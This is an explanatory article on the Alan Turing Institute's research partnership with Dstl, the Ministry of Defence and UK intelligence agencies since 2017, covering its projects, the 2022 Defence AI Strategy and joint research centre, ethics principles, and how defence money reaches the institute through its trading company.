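# The Alan Turing Institute's partnership with Dstl and the Ministry of Defence

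## The partners and the 2017 agreement

The Alan Turing Institute is the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2017 it has run a research programme with the Ministry of Defence (MoD), the ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) and the intelligence agencies. Dstl and the institute launched a joint AI research centre in 2022, and in 2025 the government demanded that the institute make defence its main work. Much of the research is not public, so the sources for the early history are announcements, event notices, an annual report and a few slide decks.

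### The institute and Dstl

The Alan Turing Institute, usually called the Turing, is a charity dating from 2015 and a company with members instead of shareholders. GCHQ (2015), the signals intelligence agency and an early partner, described it as a joint venture of the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford and Warwick, University College London, and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public research funder. EPSRC awarded it £42 million in 2015, £22 million for running costs and the rest for capital, according to the institute's *Annual Report 2020–21* (2021). The charity's object is education for the public benefit, and its policy is to award only grants that fit its objects.

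A board of trustees runs the charity, but some decisions are reserved for its members. In 2020–21, the trustees needed the members' approval to extend the term of the board's chair. Neither the MoD nor Dstl was a founding member, so defence joined as a partner and funder without a founder's say over the institute. These arrangements applied until 2021. The institute has since rewritten its constitution, after a review panel made governance changes a condition of further funding, as EPSRC's *Alan Turing Institute QQR Final Report* (2024) records.

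Most of the institute's researchers worked elsewhere. In *Introducing The Alan Turing Institute*, a talk at the University of Exeter in early 2018, its chief executive, Alan Wilson, counted 145 Turing Fellows, mostly academics with university posts, compared with 19 research fellows and 13 software engineers and data scientists. This appealed to government departments because one agreement gave them access to people in many universities.

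Dstl is the part of the MoD that does science for the armed forces or finds others to do it. It now belongs to the National Armaments Director Group, the MoD's procurement arm, and covers more than 20 fields, from chemical and biological defence to lasers and AI, according to Dstl's *From bomb‑proof pants to laser weapons*. Its scientists identified the nerve agent used in the 2018 Salisbury attack as Novichok within days. Dstl also contracts out a good deal of work, and its policy, according to its *AI and data science*, is to use suppliers in universities and industry "whenever possible".

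Dstl was looking for data scientists from outside the organisation well before it signed any agreement with the Turing. In April 2017 it opened a public contest, the Data Science Challenge, to anyone with the skills, and said it wanted entrants from beyond defence and security. Dstl's *Making sense of big data* (2017) lists the other sponsors as the Government Office for Science, the Secret Intelligence Service and MI5, the domestic security service. Entries closed on 17 May. Five days later, Dstl staff brought two problems to a week-long research event at the Turing.

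GCHQ partnered with the institute before Dstl and the Ministry of Defence did. In August 2015, when the institute was new, it agreed in principle to work with GCHQ on training and research. ITPro's *Alan Turing Institute and GCHQ embark on Big Data research* quotes Robert Hannigan, then GCHQ's director, as saying that the institute would let his researchers and their colleagues in defence "work with the best in the field". He also tied the partnership to the National Cyber Security Strategy, which called for more British people with cyber skills. The agreement was limited to methods of data analysis that people could apply in "open access and commercial environments", which are quite different from secret work.

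The Turing wanted real problems and data to work on, and new funders. One of its stated goals was to apply research to practical problems, and Wilson organised his account of the institute around eight "challenges", one of which was security.

### The agreement of June 2017

On 28 June 2017 the institute announced that it would collaborate on data science research with GCHQ and the MoD. The MoD would take part through Dstl and Joint Forces Command, which ran capabilities shared by the Navy, Army and Air Force. Research Professional News reported that the partners would concentrate on data science methods and techniques, and listed intelligent data systems, the security of cyberspace, and data privacy and trust as further areas of joint interest. The list includes no weapons or military operations, but it is broad enough to cover most of what a defence ministry might want from a data scientist.

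The same announcement named Mark Briers as strategic programme director for defence and security, in charge of both the research and the collaboration. Briers is a statistician whose 2007 Cambridge doctorate dealt with Bayesian statistics and sequential Monte Carlo, a family of methods that estimate something hidden and changing, such as the position of a moving object, by updating many random guesses as each new measurement arrives. *Cranfield joins forces with The Alan Turing Institute* (Jacob, 2019) reports that in May 2019 he became a professor of cyber security at Cranfield University in a joint appointment with the Turing, and divided his time between London and Cranfield's secure site at Shrivenham. He was later lead scientist on the NHS COVID-19 app, according to *Enterprise Operations*, a page from EIT, the research organisation he went on to join.

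The announcement did not mention MI5. Only in August 2022 did MI5 and the institute disclose that they had been working together since 2017. The Stack noted that the MoD and GCHQ had been open about their part from the start. MI5 said it came forward so that it could work more closely with the institute and with academics, according to ITPro's *MI5 reveals it has been working with an AI non-profit*. UKAuthority's *MI5 and Alan Turing Institute unveil partnership* adds that part of the work helps the agency keep up with new methods in AI.

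The secrecy is a little odd, given that MI5 had put its name to Dstl's public contest in the spring of 2017. The dates are also slightly inconsistent, since the Alan Turing Institute (2024) described a strategic partnership with GCHQ, Dstl, the MoD "and more recently MI5". That may mean only that MI5's role became public later, or that MI5 was not a full partner at first. Either way, for about five years an academic who relied on the published list of partners would not have known that MI5 was involved.

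### What the programme worked on

Briers's programme was holding open meetings within months. On 29 November 2017 it shared a day of talks at the Turing with the University Defence Research Collaboration, a network of universities that do signal processing for the military. The timetable for the collaboration's *Data Science, Signal Processing and Defence* (2017) included talks on analysing data without exposing private details, spotting unusual traffic in computer networks, telling bots from people on social media, and the shortage of labelled data for military uses of deep learning. Jordi Barr of Dstl spoke about the laboratory's challenge competitions.

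Weisi Guo, of the University of Warwick, gave a talk that day on predicting where conflict will happen. Wilson's slides show that the defence programme paid for a project on this question, and list his own name beside Guo's. The researchers treated cities as points in a network and looked for those with high "centrality", meaning that many of the network's connections run through them. They found that these places corresponded to conflict. The slides give no error rate, and this match alone does not establish that the method can forecast conflict.

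According to the notice for the University of Exeter's *Defence & Security at Turing* (2019), by July 2019 Briers could list research on cloud computing security, on automatically detecting opinion in Arabic text, and on applying Markov chain Monte Carlo, a slow but widely used statistical technique, to larger problems. In 2020–21 the programme produced a study of climate change as a threat to national security. The institute also signed an agreement with DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's defence research agency, to work on misinformation, terrorism and humanitarian aid. One aim was to use satellite images to find where people urgently needed disaster relief.

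The programme's stated aims were to support the defence and security agencies, protect the privacy and security of citizens and institutions, and help societies abroad benefit from new technology. C2D3, a data science centre at Cambridge, published these aims with a notice about a post in the programme. The notice listed the MoD's partners as Dstl and Defence Digital, the ministry's information technology arm, and did not mention Joint Forces Command.

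### From a defence problem to a Turing project

Dstl's best-documented way of bringing a problem to the institute was the Data Study Group, a five-day event where teams of researchers work on questions from outside organisations. Dstl used one to ask whether machine learning could find software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can exploit.

A Data Study Group begins with an outside organisation, which chooses a question and normally supplies the data. The institute then advertises for researchers. For the event of 11 to 15 December 2017, it wanted PhD students, postdocs and others early in their careers, set no specific prerequisites, and offered to pay for travel, lodging and food. Furner (2017) passed on the call in *Applications open for Alan Turing Institute Data Study Group* on 14 November, with five days left to apply. Successful applicants choose a challenge and work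 on it with the organisation's staff. In December 2017, an academic from Leeds spent the week working with Cabinet Office officials on the causes of extremism (University of Leeds, *Dr Kaisa Hinkkainen attends Alan Turing Institute Data Study Group*).

*Alan Turing Institute Data Study* (trallard, 2017) gives a good account of the week of the May 2017 event, written by a blogger who took part. Dstl set two problems there, a month before the partnership began. One was to recognise attacks in internet traffic, and the other was to identify places and landmarks to estimate how likely a given event was at a given location. The blogger was on a different team, which had 13 members and worked on a problem from the news and data company Thomson Reuters. Three of the company's people explained the data on Monday. The team split into about four smaller groups and spent until Wednesday morning obtaining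 and preparing the data. There was too much data, so they narrowed the question. They had the rest of Wednesday and Thursday to build models, write the report and prepare a presentation.

Dstl's software challenge had the same format. Dstl reported in *Using the power of data science to answer world-wide challenges* (2018) that about seventy researchers from universities around the country attended the event and that Dstl staff gave them technical support. The seventy were spread across all the challenges, so the team working on Dstl's was probably nearer a dozen. Dstl did not date the event, but it was probably in December 2017. The call for that month's event asked for people who knew compilers or static program analysis (examining code without running it), though none of the four advertised challenges obviously needed those skills. The institute was still waiting for one or two more partners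 to confirm, and five challenges eventually ran.

Machine learning tools of this kind are usually trained on code samples that people have labelled as flawed or sound, and then flag new code that resembles the flawed samples. Dstl did not say whether its team worked that way, describe the data or report any findings. It said that it expected to apply the results "in real world situations" and to learn where it needed more work from the Turing. The second expectation seems more realistic, because a dozen people with two days of modelling can show whether an idea deserves a full project but are unlikely to produce a reliable tool.

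Dstl liked the format. Wilson's slides quote a member of its staff who called the May 2017 week "one of the best experiences I've had working with external suppliers". This is the institute's own publicity and is weak evidence of results, although Dstl did continue to take part. In December 2018 it set a challenge on how living cells respond to hazardous materials, and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, set another on identifying a website's purpose.

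Dstl and the Defence and Security Accelerator, an MoD unit that funds outside inventors, also backed a study on detecting dangerous chemical and biological contamination on surfaces. Researchers from universities and industry looked at whether machine learning and new kinds of sensor could identify substances such as anthrax and nerve agents. Dstl's summary gives no detection rates or further detail on the method, and says only that the approach "could be safer and more efficient than current methods". "Dstl – Anthrax and nerve agent detector", a Data Study Group final report from the Turing, is probably a fuller account of the same work. Altmetric, which tracks citations of research, dates it to 11 February 2021. Dstl's account of the software challenge includes no such report.

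### The terms of the agreement

The parties presumably settled in 2017 how long the agreement would run, who would oversee it, what researchers could publish and who would need security clearance. Neither the coverage of the announcement nor Dstl's two accounts of the partnership mention any of these terms, but other documents give a few details.

The institute's general oversight rules applied. Programme directors, including Briers, managed and reported the risks of their own programmes, while the trustees kept overall responsibility. By 2021 the institute's list of main risks included a breach of export regulations and the use of its AI for "malicious or unintended purposes". The rules do not show what say the MoD or GCHQ had in choosing projects.

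The closest thing to a publication rule is GCHQ's 2015 promise to work on methods suitable for open and commercial use, made two years before the MoD joined. Some defence work was made public, including the anthrax report and the November 2017 talks. It is not stated who could withhold a paper or on what grounds.

The Data Study Groups seem to have been open to people without clearance. The call for the December 2017 event set no specific prerequisites. A year later, the Alan Turing Institute (2018) offered international delegates up to £200 towards travel to an event for which both Dstl and the National Cyber Security Centre had set problems. Those teams probably could not have worked on classified data, but they may have handled sensitive material. From 2018 the institute was building "data safe havens", closed cloud computing environments with five levels of security for data of differing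 sensitivity, and by 2021 it used them routinely at these events. Briers's base at Shrivenham suggests that some of the programme's other work needed tighter conditions.

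## The Defence AI Strategy and the joint research centre, 2022 to 2024

### The strategy of June 2022

Five years after its partnership with the Turing began, the UK Ministry of Defence published the *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022), a plan for AI across the armed forces and the department. It had four objectives: to make the organisation "AI ready", adopt AI quickly and widely, strengthen the British companies and universities that supply it, and influence how other countries develop it. Defence already had more than 200 AI research and development programmes under way, on subjects from swarming drones to predictive maintenance, but the ministry wanted to move much faster.

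The ministry divided AI into "AI Now" and "AI Next". AI Now covers mature methods that need little adaptation, such as software for managing personnel or planning maintenance. Individual commands and business units were to find and buy these themselves. AI Next covers methods that still need research. The ministry expected to lead this work centrally, with Dstl in charge of demonstrating new capabilities. Most of the Turing's defence work falls under AI Next.

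The strategy mentions the Turing several times, usually in a list. The most specific passage describes the UK Ministry of Defence's plan to work with the institute's Data-Centric Engineering programme on digital models and simulations, so that engineers could design and test equipment with less risk. The ministry also hoped to recruit through Turing Fellowships and to arrange secondments with the institute's help. It named the Turing among the centres of excellence that defence money and expertise help to shape, although the institute is a charity with its own trustees. The main text does not mention a joint research centre, but Dstl announced one a month later as part of the strategy.

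Dstl had a much larger role. Besides running the AI Next demonstrations, it was to supply staff to a new Defence AI Centre, give the department scientific advice, and work with companies and universities in the north-east from an AI laboratory in Newcastle.

Every command and major organisation had six months to respond to the strategy, and the ministry planned to refresh it after two years. In June 2026 the defence secretary and the department's most senior officials promised a new "Defence Strategic Approach to AI" in an open letter to staff, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2026). They did not say whether it would replace the 2022 strategy.

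### The policy on responsible use

A second document came out with the strategy, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). It contains five ethical principles, which the ministry wrote with the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation after consulting more than 100 experts over 18 months:

- **Human-centricity:** developers must assess a system's effects on everyone it touches, including the targets of an attack.
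- **Responsibility:** people must remain accountable for what a system does, and the MoD must define how they control it.
- **Understanding:** those who use a system, or answer for it, must know enough about how it behaves.
- **Bias and harm mitigation:** those in charge must look for unintended harms and reduce them, including after a system changes or moves to a new setting.
- **Reliability:** a system must be secure and perform as its designers intended.

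The ministry left open the use of AI in weapons but required "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. Live supervision by an operator meets this requirement, and setting the weapon's operating limits in advance can also meet it. The ministry gave the example of a ship that is under attack from hypersonic missiles and might need to open fire faster than a person could react.

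In the same document the ministry stated that the UK has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. The two positions are compatible only if a weapon that fires by itself within limits set by people does not count as fully autonomous. Human control under the policy therefore does not require a person to approve each shot.

The principles are quite general, and in 2024 the ministry issued JSP 936, a more detailed set of directives on dependable AI, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025).

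### Two centres with similar names

The Defence AI Centre (DAIC) and the research centre that Dstl set up with the Turing both date from 2022 and are easy to confuse. The DAIC belongs to the MoD, and says its core team came from three parts of the department: Defence Digital; the Future Capability Group of Defence Equipment and Support, which buys and maintains equipment; and Dstl's cyber and information systems division. The DAIC began work in April 2022, and Defence Digital's *The Defence AI Centre* (2022) announced at the end of July that it was operational, with Air Commodore David Rowland in charge.

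The DAIC's job is to get AI into use. It was to write handbooks and technical standards, give developers shared data and computing tools, and run some projects of its own. According to the trade publication Defence and Security, it takes on projects that could benefit the whole ministry, such as the large language model MODGPT, and projects difficult enough to teach it what gets in the way of using AI. One of the difficult projects is SPOTTER, which uses neural networks to find particular objects in classified satellite images so that analysts know which sites to look at first.

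Dstl and the Turing jointly launched a research centre with money from the MoD's chief scientific adviser. According to Dstl's *Launching the AI Research Centre for Defence* (2022), dated 14 July, the centre was to study the underlying problems that hold AI back. The partners expected to create at least five to eight academic posts from September 2022, and the Turing was to draw in researchers from universities around the country. Dstl did not name a director or explain which partner would have the final say over projects.

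The research centre has had several names. The original announcement, preserved in AIwire's *UK’s MoD Launches ‘Defence Centre for AI Research’* (2022), called it the Defence Centre for AI Research (DCAR). Dstl later changed the name in its own copy of the announcement to "AI Research Centre for Defence" (ARC-D). The centre is also called the Defence AI Research centre (DARe).

The link between the DAIC and DARe is Dstl, which supplied staff to the DAIC and co-founded DARe. Some of the confusion about their relationship dates from DARe's launch, when ITPro's *Government launches Defence Centre for AI Research* placed it inside the DAIC. This was a natural reading, because Dstl had written that it was forming DARe "as part of" both the strategy and the DAIC. But Dstl used the same phrase about the Defence Data Research Centre, which studies how to prepare data for AI and is plainly not a unit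 of the MoD. That centre is run by a consortium of the universities of Exeter, Liverpool and Surrey and the Digital Catapult, an innovation agency, and won the work in a competition. "Part of" therefore probably referred to a shared policy and not to a chain of command.

When a sub-committee of the House of Commons Defence Committee questioned the minister James Cartlidge and two senior officials about AI, its chair began by saying that the department had "lots of different bodies, strategies and frameworks". One of these bodies was the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, which writes the MoD's AI policy and shares responsibility with the DAIC for keeping the department's AI work coherent.

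### The Defence AI Centre after 2025

The DAIC's parent bodies have since moved. In April 2025 the MoD put Defence Digital, Defence Equipment and Support, and Dstl under a new National Armaments Director, according to *2025* by the technology trade body techUK. The Future Capability team then left Defence Equipment and Support for a new organisation, UK Defence Innovation, according to the MoD's *A new era for defence innovation*.

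The DAIC survived, and by November 2025 it was part of the MoD's Digital Function, within the National Armaments Director's group, led by Commodore Rachel Singleton. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena* describes a platform for comparing AI products that the DAIC announced that month. Up to 100 suppliers could submit models, and the platform would score them on performance, reliability, robustness and security before the MoD chose which to examine further. The platform illustrates the DAIC's purpose, which is very different from university research.

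In June 2026 the MoD also set up a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, which has £100 million and reports to the Chief of the Defence Staff. Its task of getting AI to the armed forces quickly overlaps with the DAIC's. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)* lists five related organisations, including Dstl and the government's AI Security Institute, but not the Turing. It calls the DAIC the "Defence AI and Autonomy Centre". The DAIC may have merged with the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, or the name may just be a mistake, since the ministry's *NAD Group appoints new Chief Digital and Information Officer* still used "Defence AI Centre" that August. The new digital chief's AI teams are to develop both the DAIC and the taskforce.

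### Learning from few examples

Dstl gave six examples of what DARe would study. The limits of AI models and "human-centric" AI were broad topics. The other four were more specific, and the first was learning from very little data, which Dstl called "low short learning", presumably a slip for low-shot learning.

An image classifier normally learns from hundreds or thousands of labelled pictures of each thing it has to recognise. Low-shot learning aims to use only a handful. One common method first trains a neural network on many pictures of other things, until it can turn any picture into a list of numbers, with similar objects producing similar lists. If an analyst then has five photographs of a new missile launcher, the network converts each into a list, and the average of the five lists represents the launcher. To identify the object in another picture, the system compares that picture's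 list with the average for each known object and picks the nearest.

This requires no retraining, but the results depend on what the network learned to treat as similar. A network trained on ordinary photographs may barely distinguish between two vehicles in a radar image.

Defence often has few examples for training models, because new or rare equipment appears in few pictures and those pictures may be secret. The UK Ministry of Defence conceded in the strategy that much of its data was "stove-piped, poorly curated or highly classified", which left outside partners with little to work with. It proposed to share real data where it could and otherwise to create synthetic data that resembled it. A model that does well on synthetic pictures may still fail on real ones, so someone with access to real pictures has to test it on them.

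Since 2022, large general-purpose models have come to routinely learn new tasks in text and everyday photographs from a few examples. They were probably trained on very little military radar imagery, though, so learning from a few examples is likely to be harder in defence.

### AI in wargaming

In a wargame, people play the commanders in an imagined conflict, and an umpire or a set of rules determines what happens after each move. AI could play the enemy, suggest moves to one side, or look for patterns in the records afterwards.

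The best-known game-playing programs mastered chess and Go by playing against themselves millions of times. Wargames are less suited to this method. A player usually cannot see the enemy's whole position and may have to move hundreds of units at once. If a human umpire judges the outcome, the program cannot replay the game a million times overnight. Developers can replace the umpire with a simulator, but the program may then learn tactics that exploit errors in the simulator and would fail in a real battle.

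It is also unclear what would make an AI player good. Officers often play more to find the weak points in a plan than to win, so a weaker opponent that behaves like a real adversary could teach them more than one that wins in ways nobody understands. Researchers can easily measure wins, but realism is much harder to score because there are few real wars to compare against.

In the strategy, the MoD warned that adversaries were already using AI for wargaming, and it planned its own wargames to explore how AI might affect international security. Interest in the related problem of military planning has since grown, and using AI to speed up planning is one of the 2026 taskforce's four priorities.

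### Managing many sensors

A military base may have cameras, radars and other sensors covering the same ground. Combining their reports is called fusion, and it starts with working out which reports refer to the same object. If two cameras and a radar each detect a person, there may be only one person or as many as three. A system that matches the reports incorrectly will count too many intruders or too few.

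The other half of the problem is deciding where to point the sensors next. Ten cameras that can each face eight directions have more than a billion combinations, so a computer cannot try them all while an intruder is moving. One approach is to estimate which few changes would reduce the uncertainty most, make them, and repeat the calculation with the new readings. An enemy makes this harder by hiding, jamming sensors or setting up decoys.

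The MoD already owned SAPIENT, a set of standards for connecting sensors made by different companies. Each sensor makes small decisions itself, such as whether to zoom in, and a central module gives it broader goals, so an operator doesn't have to watch every screen. The MoD reported that it had demonstrated SAPIENT with live sensors and targets in base-protection scenarios, and in a mock urban battlefield, often with little or no extra software work. It gave no figures for missed intruders, false alarms or the work saved.

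SAPIENT predates DARe and is not one of its results, but it suggests where research was still useful. Standards let a new sensor join the network, but they do not determine the best way to fuse the sensor's reports or choose its targets.

### AI ethics

The ethics research dealt with five principles that were easier to agree on than to apply. Glen Hart, a senior scientist at Dstl, described DARe as a place for "developing and applying AI ethically in defence contexts". To do this, engineers have to turn the principles into requirements that a team can design for and check.

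The MoD's principle of responsibility requires a person to answer for what a system does, but the ministry also recognised that software can affect decisions by sorting and filtering what commanders see. A commander who reads only the ten reports that a program ranked highest is formally in charge but cannot easily notice that the eleventh was the important one. The principle of understanding has a similar gap. The MoD wanted auditors to be able to check a system or its outputs well enough to satisfy the people accountable for it, but it set no general threshold and left the standard to depend on the system and its use.

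The Turing was directly connected to this policy through Mariarosaria Taddeo, an Oxford academic and "Dstl Ethics Fellow" at the institute, who sat on the MoD's AI Ethics Advisory Panel. In June 2022 the panel had 15 members, including senior officials, academics and an engineer from the arms company BAE Systems. By then it had met three times and advised on the wording of the principles and how to put them into practice.

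The panel's influence was limited. It could not make decisions, its chair was the official it advised, and it took no part in the MoD's policies on autonomous weapons or AI safety. Taddeo could therefore comment on the general principles through the panel, but not on the weapons policy where they would matter most. It is also fair to ask how independent an ethics adviser can be when the fellowship carries the name of a defence laboratory, although the MoD did publish the panel's membership and the fellowship's title.

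### Leadership and military use

Tim Watson and George Balston led the Turing's defence programme in these years. The institute also has an AI for Cyber Defence Research Centre, which researches how AI can protect computer networks. It is separate from DARe, despite the similar name, and cyber defence was not among the themes Dstl announced for DARe in 2022.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the armed forces have used anything that DARe produced. Dstl expected many of DARe's results to interest both defence and the wider economy, but set no public date for handing any over. In *Electronic Warfare*, a written answer about a different AI project, a minister said that the MoD does not routinely give detailed commentary on the "development, deployment, or performance" of AI projects, on grounds of national security (Pollard, 2026). A lack of announcements is therefore weak evidence about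 whether DARe's results have been used.

The MoD has been more open about some other uses of AI. In May 2021, a year before the strategy, soldiers from an armoured infantry brigade tried out a machine learning system that analysed terrain and other information to help them plan. The MoD reported that the system saved considerable time and produced plans at least as good as the human team's, but it published no measurements with the claim. Dstl credits the system to the MoD and industry partners. Two more British defence programmes became public in October 2023, one involving a beach-landing exercise and the other helicopter maintenance (Chuter, 2023, *Britain unveils details on AI defense programs*).

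## How defence money reaches the institute

Defence money reaches the Turing by three routes. The MoD and the intelligence agencies buy research through the institute's trading company, funders give the charity itself grants for particular purposes, and Dstl pays for some projects jointly with EPSRC. The trading company is by far the largest route, bringing in £14.4 million in the year to March 2025, or 29% of the institute's income, but the published accounts do not show how much of that came from the MoD.

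### Contracts through Turing Innovations Limited

The Alan Turing Institute, a charity, owns all of Turing Innovations Limited, the company that receives the income from the defence and security partnership. Much of the money then passes to the institute, which bills the company for staff time and other costs. These bills came to £8.5 million in 2024–25, or 60% of the company's spending, according to the institute's accounts for that year. In 2019–20 they were under £0.5 million.

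A UK charity generally pays no tax on profits from trade that directly serves its charitable purpose. Profits from other trade can be taxable, and losses on a contract could use up money meant for charitable work. A trading company is legally separate, so the charity is not normally liable for its debts. The company can also donate its profits to the charity and deduct the donation from its taxable profits. The institute does not give its reason for using a trading company in the accounts, but one possible reason is that private research for an intelligence agency might not count as education for the public benefit.

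The company's donations come a year after its profits. It made a profit of £980,110 in 2023–24 and gave the charity £980,109 the next year under Gift Aid, the tax scheme for charitable donations. Its profit fell from nearly £2 million in 2022–23 to £0.3 million in 2024–25, while its income rose from £5.6 million to £14.4 million. Defence contracts now leave little profit for the institute's other research, although the charity's bills may include a contribution to its overheads.

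### Grants for a particular purpose

Some defence funders give grants to the charity itself. The charity must spend each grant on the agreed purpose, and it keeps the money in a "restricted fund" with its own line in the accounts.

The clearest defence example is Singapore's DSO National Laboratories, which funds work with the Turing's defence programme on complex datasets that mix images, text and audio. The restricted fund for this work began 2024–25 with £1.4 million, received another £0.8 million, and ended the year with £0.8 million. DSO also gave the institute £0.2 million in unrestricted funding.

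British defence grants are harder to find. The notes to the 2024–25 accounts do not list the MoD or Dstl as a source of grants, but they include £4.2 million under "other research grants". The institute also has a fund that combines smaller awards from charities, businesses and government departments. Some of this money could come from defence.

### A project funded jointly with EPSRC

Dstl and EPSRC share the cost of several schemes, including doctoral training centres and research hubs for AI and quantum technology. One aim is to train people in subjects where defence is short of specialists. Dstl's *Partnering with the EPSRC funds vital defence research* describes a Turing-led project, AI Intelligence Triage and Acquisition Support for Human-centred Analysis (AiTASHA). The project has £1.25 million over two years, and its other members are Warwick, Southampton, Heriot-Watt and Cardiff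 universities.

AiTASHA came out of a "sandpit", a week-long workshop that EPSRC organised on using AI to support decisions in defence and national security. At a sandpit, people who may never have met usually form teams, develop ideas and pitch them within the week, whereas researchers applying for an ordinary grant write a proposal and wait for reviewers. This one brought together 60 people, including academics, government scientists and officials with problems to solve. Together they spent more than 1,500 hours on it, and two projects won funding.

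Richard Walters of the Turing, who leads AiTASHA, credits the format with filtering ideas quickly and giving academics long conversations with the people who would use the results. He was a winner in the contest, which may have shaped his view. A week away suits some researchers better than others, and those who did not attend could not compete.

The project is for intelligence analysts, who have more data than they can read and must decide whether to risk gathering more. AiTASHA is meant to recommend which existing data they should look at first and which new data would be most useful to collect. A standard statistical method for this is to work out how much each item could change the analyst's assessment.

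Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a ship is carrying weapons. Satellite photographs show covered cargo on 80% of ships that carry weapons and on 10% of ships that do not. If a photograph of this ship shows covered cargo, the probability of weapons rises to (0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1), or 67%. If it shows no covered cargo, the probability falls to about 5%, so the photograph is worth having either way. An informant who reports weapons equally often whether or not a ship carries them would leave the probability at 20%, so the analyst should not take any risk to ask him.

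AiTASHA combines statistics with deep learning, so its methods are probably more elaborate than this. It also has to produce reasons that an analyst can check and defend, and it includes research on ethics and how people work with such tools.

The sources differ on the size of the grant. Cardiff University's *New research consortium will use AI to support and enhance intelligence analysis* (2025) puts it at £1.2 million, and the University of Warwick's *New research consortium will use AI to support national security analysts* puts it at £1 million. Both name EPSRC as the funder, and neither attributes any of the money to Dstl. Defence Online (2026) gives Dstl's figure of £1.25 million and describes the project as a result of Dstl's partnership with EPSRC. None of the three gives Dstl's share. If EPSRC pays the whole grant and recovers part of it from Dstl, the institute's accounts will probably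 list the money under research councils, where a reader looking for defence income would miss it.

The sums are small. Even the highest figure comes to £625,000 a year for five institutions, about 4% of what Turing Innovations Limited received in 2024–25.

### The accounts for 2024–25

The institute and its trading company had a combined income of £49.0 million in the year to 31 March 2025:

| Source | Income | Share |
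|---|---|---|
| Research councils | £22.7m | 46% |
| Turing Innovations Limited | £14.4m | 29% |
| Strategic and other research partners | £9.5m | 19% |
| Other trading, investments and donations | £2.4m | 5% |

The £14.4 million is the combined contribution of GCHQ, Dstl, MI5 and the MoD, which the institute counts as a single partner called "UK Defence and Security". The institute does not publish what each one pays. GCHQ may pay a good deal of it, since the 2020–21 accounts label the company's fund for the previous year "GCHQ – Defence and Security".

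Some of Turing Innovations Limited's income seems to come from outside government. *Financial history THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE*, published by the Charity Commission for England and Wales, puts the institute's income from government contracts in 2024–25 at £12.9 million. Even if all those contracts went through the company, it received at least £1.4 million from other sources. The MoD and Dstl therefore probably paid less than £12.9 million in total through contracts, and possibly much less, but they may have paid more through grants and joint projects.

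The institute also awarded £477,337 to GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre in 2024–25. The accounts do not include the purpose of the award.

The institute as a whole spent £58.1 million, £9.2 million more than it received, and covered the gap from its reserves. Much of the shortfall was planned, since the institute was spending grants from earlier years and money it had set aside for new projects.

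### Growth since 2019

The earliest income figure for the company's defence work is £2.1 million in 2019–20, in the accounts of the Alan Turing Institute (2021). The defence fund already held £0.4 million when that year began, so some money had arrived before April 2019, but it is unclear how much the partners paid in the first two years of the agreement. Income then stayed below £3 million until 2022 and grew quickly afterwards:

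| Year to March | Turing Innovations Limited | Institute's total income | Company's share | All other income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | £2.9m | £37.3m | 8% | £34.4m |
| 2022 | £2.7m | £51.1m | 5% | £48.4m |
| 2023 | £5.6m | £52.5m | 11% | £46.8m |
| 2024 | £10.3m | £44.2m | 23% | £33.9m |
| 2025 | £14.4m | £49.0m | 29% | £34.6m |

The total for 2024 is a corrected figure, because the institute had overclaimed £0.8 million from EPSRC.

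Nearly all of the institute's income growth between 2021 and 2025 came through the trading company, which holds the defence partnership. Income from everything else, not adjusted for inflation, was almost the same in both years.

Other income rose for a time. The Alan Turing Institute (2022) recorded a one-off £10 million from EPSRC and £12.1 million for the AI for Science and Government programme. The programme brought in another £9.1 million the next year, according to the Alan Turing Institute (2023), and was to end in December 2023. In October 2020 the institute cut the contribution it asked of each partner university from £1 million to £300,000, and total contributions fell from £13 million in 2019–20 to £4 million in 2022–23. Defence became a larger part of the institute partly because these other sources shrank.

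The latest accounts on the commission's register are for 2024–25. Charities have ten months to file, so the 2025–26 accounts are not due until the end of January 2027.

### Contract terms and renewals

The accounts give the company's income for each year, but not the length, total value or renewal date of any defence contract. They show that the partners kept paying after 2017, but not whether the partners extended the original agreement or replaced it. The Alan Turing Institute (2024) called the arrangement simply the "defence and security commercial partnership".

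Dstl's *Serapis Tasking Form*, a procurement document, gives more detail about the plans for the joint research centre. In early 2022 Dstl wanted to set up two "AI innovation hubs", a central one at the Turing for general research and a "satellite" at a university to work on data. The form invited the engineering consultancy Frazer-Nash to propose how to set up the satellite. Serapis is a framework agreement, which lets Dstl order research from contractors it has already approved. The central hub presumably became DARe, and the satellite was probably the Defence Data Research Centre.

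Dstl had set aside £3.8 million for each hub, with £800,000 in 2022–23 and £1.5 million in each of the next two years. It hoped to extend the funding to five years, ending in March 2027, if it got approval. The form is a plan, not a contract with the Turing, so the institute may have received a different sum. The institute's latest accounts end on the same day as the first three years of funding, so they cannot show whether Dstl granted the extension.

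Turing Innovations Limited received £11.7 million more in defence income in 2024–25 than in 2021–22. If the payments followed the plan, the DARe hub accounts for £1.5 million of that increase, or about an eighth. The rest must have come from other work, which the accounts do not itemise.

The form also sets out working principles for both hubs. Dstl and each hub would agree a "problem book" of fairly broad problems, and the hub would then choose its own approach. A Dstl scientist would normally join the team for each task. The hub would usually own the intellectual property it created, while the government could use the results for its own purposes. Dstl encouraged peer-reviewed papers and did not expect most staff to need security clearance for their daily work. It wanted the hubs to find other funders, but ruled out industry because of possible disputes over who owned the results.

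Dstl kept firmer control of the money. A technical group with a Dstl chair would choose the tasks, review them every six months and stop any that looked unpromising. The chair would settle disputes. The hub would be paid every three months, only for completed work that satisfied the group. Dstl wrote these rules with the satellite in mind, and the Turing may have negotiated different ones.

### The £100 million core grant

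The institute's largest single source of income is its core grant from EPSRC, which covers general running costs, including rent at the British Library. The trustees are free to decide how to use the rest. In May 2024 EPSRC awarded £100 million over five years, starting at £18 million in 2024–25 and rising by £1 million a year to £22 million in 2028–29. This was a large increase on the previous two years, when the core grant was about £10 million a year. Some press reports have wrongly described the award as £100 million a year, about twice the institute's entire income.

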